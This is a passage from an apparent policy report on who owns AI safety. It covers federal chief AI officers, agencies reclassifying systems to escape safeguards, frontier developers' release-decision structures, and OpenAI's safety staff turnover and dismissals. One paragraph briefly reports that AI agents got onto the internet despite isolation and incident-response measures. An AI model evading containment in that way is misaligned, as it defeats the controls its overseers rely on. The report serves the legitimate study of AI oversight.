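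Counts of recorded incidents are particularly misleading, because a good officer encourages people to report incidents. The number recorded equals the number that occurred multiplied by the share that someone noticed and wrote down. Suppose a system produces 100 faults a month and staff record 20 percent of them. A new owner halves the faults to 50 but also persuades staff to record 60 percent. Recorded faults rise from 20 to 30 a month, and an executive who reads only the log will conclude that the owner has made matters worse. A bad owner can lower the count without preventing any faults, for example by making the reporting form longer.

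The SENIC researchers reviewed patients' charts instead of relying on hospitals' own counts of infections. They realized that an infection control program might also change what doctors wrote in the charts, since a doctor who expects someone to look for infections may order more tests. *Effect of an infection surveillance and control program on the accuracy* describes a separate study, in one hospital, of whether a new program would distort the chart reviews this way.

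An organization can use the approach by having independent graders check random samples of an AI system's answers before and after it appoints an owner. This takes more work than counting complaints. Graders would need to read about 23,500 answers from each period to have a good chance of detecting even a halving of the assistant's 0.2 percent error rate.

### How far the results apply to AI

The more successful arrangements gave people time to do the job, good information, and a way to influence those who could fix the problem. SENIC's infection control nurses had a limited number of beds to cover, and surgeons heard the results. Stulz and colleagues' interviewees stressed direct access to the bank's senior risk staff. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, which found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns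 in 2007 and 2008. Having a risk committee made no difference. The study gives some support for a reporting line that bypasses the executives who profit from taking risks.

The studies provide much less evidence about the power to stop a system, because none of them isolated the effect of a veto. An infection control physician mostly had to persuade surgeons, which apparently worked well when the surgeons were shown their own figures. Seniority in a bank presumably makes it easier for a risk officer to block a trade, but Ellul and Yerramilli measured officers' pay and rank, not the trades they blocked. The case for giving AI owners the power to stop a system therefore depends more on the accident inquiries, in which people raised the right objection but could not enforce it.

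Hospitals also had advantages that AI operators often lack. The definition of a urinary tract infection changes little from year to year, and hospital staff already knew many ways to prevent one. An AI vendor can change the system overnight, and the department that discovers a fault may not be able to repair it. Sending error rates to the vendor's engineers, the equivalent of telling surgeons their infection rates, does little good unless the contract obliges the engineers to respond. It is also unknown how many AI systems one owner can look after. The figure of one nurse per 250 beds came from a study of hundreds of hospitals, and there is no comparable study for AI.

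Bank risk officers face pressures closer to those inside a company that makes money from AI. Such a company may promote an expert who sees safety mainly as a way to release products faster, much as banks promoted risk managers who offered higher returns. Product teams may also take less care once a safety owner exists. An employer can limit this licensing effect by keeping each team answerable for faults in its own work and making the safety owner responsible for checking that the team meets that duty.

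Large organizations could fairly easily produce better evidence than any of these studies. A company or government department with 60 AI systems of similar importance can rarely find 60 good owners at once. It could randomly choose 30 systems to get owners first, give those owners the same powers, and have outsiders grade samples from all 60. Any difference after six months would then not depend on which managers had wanted an owner. The organization would still have to handle serious faults in the other 30 systems in the usual way, and owners who advised colleagues would make the effect harder to measure. Even so, it would learn whether appointing an owner made a difference, and decades of research on bank risk officers have not established the equivalent for banks.

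## Audits of AI officers in government

In 2024 the US federal government required every agency to name a chief AI officer at about the same time. This left no comparison group of agencies without an officer, but it has produced a large public record of inventories, compliance plans and audits. There is good evidence on whether agencies have an officer, patchy evidence on whether they have the required paperwork, and almost no evidence on whether their AI systems behave any better.

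### Federal AI duties before 2024

Agencies often neglected their AI duties before they had chief AI officers. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked 45 requirements from two presidential orders and an act of Congress, all dating from 2019 and 2020. In late 2022 they could confirm that the government had carried out about 27 percent of the requirements. It had missed the deadline for another 16 percent, and they could not determine whether it had met the remaining 58 percent. They searched only public material, so agencies may have done some of the work without publicizing it.

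The neglect was clearest where agencies had to publish plans or inventories. Of 41 agencies that were probably required to publish a plan for regulating AI, five had done so. The five include the Department of Energy, whose plan had "None" in every section. Even by the most generous count, 47 percent of agencies had not published the required inventory of their AI uses.

Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders, made worse by vague orders. They asked a member of the committee in charge which agencies had to write a plan, and got no answer. An agency that can't tell whether a requirement applies to it may fail to comply in good faith.

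In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 35 recommendations about unmet AI duties. In one, it recommended that the White House budget office issue guidance, including on identifying "responsible AI officials". GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a September report on government-wide AI requirements, found that agencies had implemented four of the 35 by July 2025.

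### What the rules now require

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* gave each agency 60 days from March 2024 to name a chief AI officer. It carried out an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That April, OMB director Russell Vought issued a replacement that kept the officers and most of the safeguards. It lowered the minimum rank for officers at smaller agencies by one civil service grade, but those at the 24 largest must still be senior executives or the equivalent.

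Vought lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, ruling on benefits and screening job applicants. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. An official who thinks a listed use does not qualify must explain why in writing and notify the chief AI officer.

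The phrase "principal basis" is open to interpretation. A claimant who follows a wrong answer from the benefits department's assistant may lose money. But the department does not use the answer to decide the claim, so an official could argue that the assistant is not high-impact. If that argument succeeded, none of the minimum practices would apply.

There are seven of these practices:

- testing before deployment
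- an impact assessment, including an independent review and the signature of the person who accepts the risk
- monitoring after deployment
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- human review and appeals for people affected by decisions
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the 2024 and 2025 memoranda. The 2025 version dropped requirements to notify the public in plain language and to let people opt out of some uses. It also exempted small pilots that the chief AI officer certifies. Under the 2024 version, the officer or an advisory board did the independent review, but now any employee who did not help develop the system can do it. This saves the officer time, but the reviewer may be too junior to be taken seriously.

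The 2025 rules allow waivers on the same two grounds as the 2024 rules, that complying would increase overall risk or would unacceptably impede critical operations, though Langevin also calls the new standard more permissive. The bigger change is that agencies can no longer ask OMB for up to a year more to comply. The 2025 rules gave every agency until April 3, 2026 to document the practices, waive them or stop the use.

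OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report their waivers as well as their AI uses. It lets them consolidate reporting for certain widely used commercial AI, so an office assistant that thousands of employees use may not get its own entry.

### Who got the job

By October 2024, the 24 largest agencies had all publicly named an AI officer, as had nine of the 11 other independent agencies with at least 1,000 employees. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun et al., 2025) found named officers at only 80 of 266 agencies overall. But the 266 include many bureaus inside larger departments, and the rules were somewhat unclear about whether each bureau needed its own officer.

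Of those 80 officers, 71 already had another senior post, most often as chief information officer or chief data officer. Only the Justice Department had appointed someone from outside government, a computer science professor. Some officers told Wang and colleagues that an insider already knows the agency's systems and people, and that a small agency may not have enough AI work for a full-time post. Officers at larger agencies saw more benefit in a dedicated role, because questions from Congress, oversight bodies and journalists took up so much time.

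Combining posts also creates a conflict of interest. A chief information officer is usually responsible for buying systems and getting them running. If the same person is chief AI officer, they may have to decide whether to waive a safeguard for a system that their own staff installed.

Most officers also had little money. About 65 percent of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budgets. Those that did asked for an average of $270,000 to support the officer's work, perhaps enough for one or two experienced staff. The Defense Department was the main exception, proposing $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer.

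Turnover adds to the problem. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*, reported the departure of the federal chief information officer, who was also a chief AI officer. When someone with two posts leaves, both fall vacant. An agency must tell OMB within 30 days that its chief AI officer has changed, but the rules do not require the outgoing officer to leave a list of known faults.

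### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Their replies and updated inventories varied widely:

| Agency | What it reported | What it changed or left unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses | Retired four others or moved them back to development |
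| Labor | One high-impact use, with all practices in place | Paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with "proper guardrails" by its spokesperson's account | Had not finished the independent review or the monitoring protocols |
| State | Two high-impact uses that met some requirements | Gave no information about appeals; retired a third use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | A review of its AI uses, still under way | Had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet comply; reclassified another |
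| Energy | No reply | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had neither replied nor posted updates. Some of them run the systems that most need checking. Homeland Security, for example, uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs its agents take during operations. A budget dispute had partly shut down the department for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year.

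The deadline made some agencies choose between documenting a system and withdrawing it, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep it. It is less clear how many dangerous systems the rule stopped, because agencies gave few reasons for retiring particular uses, and some may have been projects nobody wanted any more.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 AI uses in their 2025 inventories, 445 of them high-impact. Over 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies had posted most of these inventories before the April deadline, so the figure mainly measures how much work remained, not how many agencies broke the rules.

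The inventories are also unreliable. An agency may have tested a system without recording it, or may have filled in a field with an answer that conveys very little, such as the Department of Energy's "None". Labor has a detailed impact assessment form, but according to Langevin the completed assessments do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot judge them. The inventories may also omit some uses. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* describes an audit of the Small Business Administration, one of the agencies that had listed no high-impact uses.

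### Reclassifying instead of waiving

An agency whose high-impact system lacks a required practice can fix the system, stop using it, ask its chief AI officer for a waiver, or reclassify the system as not high-impact. A waiver requires a risk assessment, yearly certification and a report to OMB within 30 days, and it covers only the practices it names. An agency in a hurry has a reason to prefer reclassification, because it removes all seven practices at once and the rules do not require anyone to certify it again.

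Agencies have rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one in use, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Department of Energy's chief AI officer had waived the tool's independent review, although it needed no waiver because the inventory did not class it as high-impact. Two agencies whose compliance plans Langevin examined expected to grant none. Agencies may need few waivers because they are complying, but they may equally have found an easier way to avoid the requirements.

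Reclassification was more common. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the downgraded uses included software for triaging threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Agencies also gave the high-impact label to eight uses they had not flagged in 2024.

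Some downgrades are surely correct. The two systems that Energy reclassified were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and office assistants rarely determine anyone's rights. The FBI software is more worrying because, although an agent still decides what to do about each threat, an agent may not read the threats it ranks last for a long time.

The personnel office has since encouraged a similar reading for hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (August 2026) reported the office's view that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. Pre-employment screening is on Vought's list of presumed high-impact uses, so the distinction depends on how much weight recruiters give the output in practice, which may be a great deal when a recruiter has 900 applications.

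NASA made a similar choice before the Columbia accident when it declined to classify a foam loss as an anomaly. How often chief AI officers overrule reclassifications would be a better test of their independence than how many waivers they grant.

### Faults that nobody had to write down

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. None of the four agencies had a process for systematically collecting lessons from such purchases. Officials said their agencies' policies did not require one, and the auditors confirmed this by reading the policies.

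The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, had bought a model that assessed damage to buildings from aerial photographs. Staff found that it had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the feedback, and FEMA extended its use of the vendor by 12 months. GAO warned that other FEMA staff using the same contract might not benefit from what their colleagues had learned.

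A fault that nobody records can recur without anyone recognizing it. If staff in Florida discover that a model misjudges mobile homes but don't record it, staff in Oklahoma will treat the same fault as a new problem. Each group may handle it sensibly, but an owner needs a record of both cases to argue that the vendor should repair the model or that the agency should stop using it.

The contract can also give an owner few terms to enforce. FEMA officials bought another tool, which helped communities write disaster plans, through an existing contract to save time, and then could not require the vendor to test it after the purchase. A vendor that supplied maintenance software to the General Services Administration added a chatbot that the agency had not requested. Nobody had specified what the chatbot should do, so it is hard to tell when it is failing.

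Agencies can improve their AI contracts with experience. Officials on Maven, a military program that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, learned that their early contracts were too vague to hold vendors to account, so they wrote more precise requirements into later ones. But Maven is a large program that kept buying the same kind of thing. A small office making its first purchase needs to learn from other buyers.

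GAO did not choose the 13 purchases in its audit to be representative, and it did not establish that the damage model's faults had affected later disasters. Homeland Security said in February 2026 that FEMA had retired both tools. All four agencies accepted the recommendation to start collecting lessons, and Homeland Security promised new guidance by July. GAO has listed the recommendations to Defense and Homeland Security as open on its website, as it does until it confirms what an agency has done.

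### Has any system improved?

To tell whether having an owner improves an AI system, an auditor would need the system's error rate before and after someone took charge of it, or a comparison with similar systems that had no owner. The inventories record whether an agency tested a system, but not whether the system got better. Veterans Affairs supplied the fullest paperwork in April, but three months earlier its inspector general had warned that the department's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI chat tools used in patient care. Both accounts could be accurate, because the tools may not have been among the 90 uses in the inventory.

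The number of AI uses an agency reports is also a poor measure of its AI officer's work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a July report on generative AI, found that 11 agencies had listed 571 AI uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Agencies were using more AI, but OMB had also clarified what they should report, and a good officer raises the count by persuading people to report more.

The best-documented case of an agency dropping a system because of its results came more than a year before OMB required chief AI officers. Veterans Affairs bought software that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. Officials decided that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost, and retired it in January 2023, before regular use began. Staff did not record what they had learned, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

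Defenders of chief AI officers can fairly say it is too early to judge the officers. Most took up the role in 2024, the rules changed a year later, and the deadline for the minimum practices passed only in April 2026. Their record also compares well with earlier efforts. Wang and colleagues found that 86 percent of large agencies had published a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI, compared with 12 percent for the earlier regulatory plans. The two duties covered different sets of agencies, but the improvement is too large for that difference alone to explain.

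Newness is a weaker excuse for missing paperwork. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, which he called "a pretty decent runway even for government agencies."

The more serious criticism is that one official cannot know hundreds of systems. Brookings found that the average large agency reported 211 AI uses in 2025, up from 114 a year earlier. A full-time officer working 1,800 hours a year could give each use about eight and a half hours. An officer who spent a quarter of their time on AI could give each about two hours, barely enough to read an impact assessment and too little to question it.

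The officer's job is arguably to make sure that somebody knows each system, not to know them all personally. High-impact uses are about 12 percent of the total, so a full-time officer who concentrated on these could spend nearly 70 hours a year on each at an average large agency, and 20 hours at Veterans Affairs, which has 90 deployed. This division of labor is reasonable if agencies classify their systems correctly, but if they don't, the officer will spend those hours on the wrong systems and may never look at the faulty one.

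### Australia's use-case owners

Australia requires government agencies to name two kinds of accountable official. The first version of its policy for responsible use of AI in government, which took effect in September 2024, required each agency to designate an official accountable for implementing the policy, but not for the agency's individual AI systems. Version 2.0, in force since December 2025, adds an accountable owner for each AI use case within the policy's scope. It also requires agencies to keep an internal register of those use cases and assess their impact. The policy does not apply to the defence portfolio or the intelligence agencies.

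The closest American equivalent to the Australian owner is the person who accepts the risk of a high-impact use. The US rules require that person to sign the impact assessment but do not say that they must keep watching the system afterwards. An Australian owner remains linked to one system and can learn its faults in a way that an agency-wide official can't.

The owner still needs power, which the government lawyers in the Robodebt scheme lacked. The owner also needs independence, which is hard to keep for someone who has promised savings from the service. The accountable official could check such an owner if the official hears about complaints directly instead of relying on the owner's summary.

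Agencies are phasing in the new requirements during 2026, so it is too soon to evaluate the owners. In an audit published in early 2025, the national auditor judged the Australian Taxation Office's arrangements for adopting AI only partly effective and found that most of its models in use lacked a completed data ethics assessment. A follow-up audit in a few years could build on these findings by checking whether models with named owners have better paperwork. The auditor would learn more by also testing whether those models make fewer mistakes.

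## Written assignments of AI safety duties and the people who hold them

Governments ordered their agencies to name AI officers, while the companies that build the most capable models mostly designed their own safety roles and described them in published policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability among the features these policies share and describes it as an intention to set up internal and external oversight. The policies differ in how much power they give the overseers.

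### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Before a release, staff test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. If the model is above a danger threshold, staff also report on its safeguards. The group can then recommend the release, more tests or stronger safeguards.

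The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The group settles some questions itself, such as whether the framework applies in a doubtful case.

One advantage is that the chief executive, who has to accept the risk, cannot later attribute that decision to a committee. OpenAI also promises to document the group's reasoning and to give employees a summary on request, so at least some colleagues could find out that the chief executive had overruled the group. But the chief executive is also responsible for revenue and release dates, and helps choose the advisers who might object.

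Under the framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could also delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The committee kept that authority under OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who let the company restructure. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever used that authority.

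Anthropic gives its safety officer more formal power. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. Before going ahead, they must share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Because both must agree, the officer has something close to a veto, provided the officer is willing to use it against the chief executive.

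Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Few people could know the models better, but the role required him to judge the safety of work that was partly his own. The officer's power depends on the terms of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready, and Kaplan defended the change in an interview with Time.

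Google DeepMind assigns these decisions to groups. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, leaves approval to "appropriate" corporate governance bodies and gives three examples. An outsider cannot tell which body would decide a given case or who its members are.

| Developer and version | Who advises | Who decides | Who else hears of it or can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
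| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports, with internal and outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before the release |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff who test the model and draft a response plan | One or more of the company's review councils | Governments, in some cases where a model poses an unmitigated risk to public safety |

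When a model reaches the highest danger level, "Critical," OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might already be at the Critical level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still working on the update.

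OpenAI kept many Astra workloads on hold but let some training and testing continue under stricter security requirements it had just written. This complied with the framework only if those requirements amount to a Critical standard. The chief executive makes final decisions under the framework, so the person who most needs the model to ship could also decide whether OpenAI had satisfied the rule for stopping it. OpenAI did accept expensive delays, which counts in its favor, but the rule would be easier to enforce if someone other than the chief executive interpreted it.

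OpenAI also does not make clear who makes the final decision when the 30-minute limit for investigating its most serious alerts expires. It says these alerts page the safety, security and research teams, and that it expects "those teams" to pause the activity if time runs out. Paging three teams makes it more likely that someone is awake to respond. But the research team presumably wants its training run to finish, and OpenAI does not explain what happens if the teams disagree. It could solve this by naming one person on each shift to decide.

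### What the law requires

European rules come closest to requiring an owner. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to divide up responsibility for "systemic" risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The code describes one division that it will presume to be adequate:

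| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Owning the risk, including the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of research, with parts delegated to managers below them |
| Supporting and monitoring the owners | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
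| Checking that all this works | Internal or external auditors |

This division of duties addresses two problems that troubled banks. A head of research who owns the risk cannot leave it to a risk officer, as trading desks may have done. The executive who monitors the head of research has no research targets to meet. However, the code doesn't require that executive to have a veto, and a company can comply with the code through another arrangement that suits its structure.

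OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy this code and a Californian law, assigns responsibility mainly to legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for European purposes. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release. Making a legal entity responsible does not establish which person should read alerts and notice when two are connected. OpenAI calls the document a public summary, so the fuller version may identify the executives.

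The framework, which OpenAI (2026) announced on May 28, also shows how little readers can learn about daily practice from a published policy. According to OpenAI, models run in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections, and an incident response plan sets out how to judge an incident's severity and notify the right teams. Neither measure worked as described when agents got onto the internet that same month, though the document may have been accurate about what was supposed to happen.

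The AI Act regulates organizations that use AI as well as those that build it. A deployer of a "high-risk" system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The system's design must allow those people to disregard its output or stop it. Few other AI rules require the overseer to have any authority. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, though the department whose assistant only answers questions could argue that the list does not cover that assistant. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them by up to 16 months.

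An overseer in this sense is not necessarily a safety owner. A clerk may have full authority to reject a wrong decision about one claimant but no way to find out that the model makes the same mistake every week.

American state laws mostly leave the choice of owner to the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe the internal governance practices that put their safety frameworks into effect, but not to name a responsible officer. Its rules on internal reporting are more specific. Developers must give employees who assess or manage the most serious risks an anonymous way to report them, and must update the reporting employee every month on the investigation. They must also share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, which would make it harder for an executive to claim ignorance.

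A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it on California's model. Illinois instead requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who can see the records and ask who made a decision may learn more than someone who reads a job title in a policy.

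Publishing a policy also carries legal risk. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general had accused the company of deceptive safety claims. If courts treat safety statements as promises, companies will have a stronger reason to keep them, but also a reason to promise less. A policy that refers to "appropriate internal teams" is much easier to comply with than one that gives a particular manager an hour to respond.

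### Changes in OpenAI's safety leadership

People leave their posts and companies reorganize, though policies describe the posts as if they were permanent. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, left in a restructuring in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. OpenAI had now placed its safety organization under a research leader twice in under two years.

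The merger is reasonable in one respect: safety staff who work alongside researchers hear about problems earlier and can influence a model while it is still in training, when changes are easier. Dennis Thompson noted that an overseer's best information tends to come from friendly colleagues. But the merger also reduces independence, because the executive who decides how seriously to take a safety objection is now also responsible for research. Under the European code, such an executive could own the risk but could not be the person who monitors the owner. OpenAI may have someone else in that monitoring role, perhaps its chief compliance officer, but its public documents do not identify anyone.

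News of the change came a day before the Hugging Face break-in began, so the company had an interim head of safety systems while it handled a major incident. There is no published evidence that this affected its response.

A few weeks later, OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed over whether one of the company's safety teams, the preparedness team, still existed. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and added the company's denial a day later. OpenAI said it had not disbanded the team and that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it now called head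 of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

Both sides agree that senior people now handle different subjects separately. They disagree largely about whether those people still form a team, which matters less than who combines their findings. Specialists can study one subject in more depth, but the Hugging Face incident involved both security and model behavior. According to OpenAI, Jain is the person who should now see both. Constantin notes that OpenAI had not previously named the executive responsible, so for a time outsiders could not have known whom to ask.

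Such assignments can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 lists the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. By mid-August, one of them had left, and the company was publicly denying that it had disbanded the other's team.

Several people in these posts have left OpenAI since 2024. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* lists the 2024 departures of Jan Leike, who led work on controlling future AI systems, and Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for advanced AI. Andrea Vallone, who led research on safety and mental health, left about a year after Brundage, and OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the head of ethics and the chief futurist were also leaving that August. Executives in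 sales and operations left in the same period, so the turnover extended beyond people focused on safety.

An organization that relies on several named people should expect some of them to leave. If a system has five role-holders and each has a one-in-three chance of leaving within a year, the chance that all five stay through the year is 13 percent (two-thirds to the fifth power). A successor can take over a title in a day, as Jain did, but may take months to learn which alarms colleagues ignore. None of the published accounts of these departures describes what the outgoing leaders handed over.

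### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. The three say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were about safety concerns.

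Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that examined the incident. He says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He received nothing in writing. Balesni says the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

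OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. It has not published evidence that would let an outsider check this. None of the three responded to NPR's interview requests, so their side comes from a letter and online posts. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employer can have a genuine complaint about how someone handled information and still enforce the rule more strictly against a critic.

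Korbak's case shows why a role like his needs written limits. His job was to talk to METR, but a company investigating a break-in has legitimate secrets to protect. Without rules written in advance on what the contact person may share and who settles doubtful cases, the contact person has to guess, and a later manager can treat a wrong guess as misconduct. The new program that OpenAI announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has protocols for discussions with employees and for resolving disputes. METR is one of the program's four assessors, so Balesni's fear that OpenAI would use the firings to cut ties with METR has not come true.

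The dismissed researchers say the firings discouraged former colleagues from speaking freely, but according to an internal memo, OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Even if the memo is accurate, an engineer who knows that three safety researchers were dismissed but not why may reasonably decide to stay quiet. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democratic members of Congress had asked Sam Altman, the chief executive, to protect whistleblowers.

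European law already protects comparable roles in other fields. The EU's data protection regulation forbids an organization from dismissing its data protection officer for performing their tasks. That rule would not have resolved the OpenAI dispute, because the two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. The rule for significant banks would help more, because it requires the board, in its supervisory role, to approve the removal of the head of risk management in advance. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule for people who investigate incidents, which would require executives to justify a dismissal to someone outside their own chain of command.

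### Interviews with people who do the work

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", their term for staff in Silicon Valley companies whose job is to deal with ethical problems. They found that ethics owners had to work within three common beliefs: that talented engineers would find the right answer, that most problems had technical fixes, and that the market limited what a company could do. An ethics owner could more easily propose a new testing tool than argue against building the product.

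For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations. The practitioners said their organizations mostly reacted to outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and had decision-making structures that lacked accountability and rewarded the wrong things. For example, a product manager whose bonus depends on the number of users has little reason to welcome a colleague who wants to remove a popular feature. The interviewees wanted their organizations to anticipate harm and to include a product's effect on society when measuring its results.

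The clearest account of turnover is *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with 25 people responsible for bringing ethics into product development. These workers had trouble getting attention in companies organized around launches, and could not easily express their goals in the metrics that managers used. Without formal power, they had to persuade colleagues, and frequent reorganizations broke up those relationships and forced them to start again. Raising a problem was therefore a personal risk, especially for workers from marginalized groups.

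More authority might have made these workers less dependent on personal relationships. An owner who can refuse a release doesn't need every product manager to like them, but they still need colleagues to tell them what is going wrong, so reorganizations would remain a problem.

Engineers outside these roles often assume that someone else is responsible. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers about questions from responsible AI guidelines. Many considered the questions beyond their power or outside their job. Engineers build software from modules that pass through many hands, so an engineer could sincerely believe that the previous or next person in the chain should worry about harm. This experience of the problem of many hands suggests that an owner has to tell each team which questions it is responsible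 for.

Even engineers who are sure they have found a problem may not be able to fix it. Widder and colleagues (2023) collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees for *It's about Power*. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether an industry should exist. Organizational incentives limited what people could do, as did insecure personal circumstances, such as a visa that depended on the job. An owner in that position might have formal authority over every decision but be unable to risk using it.

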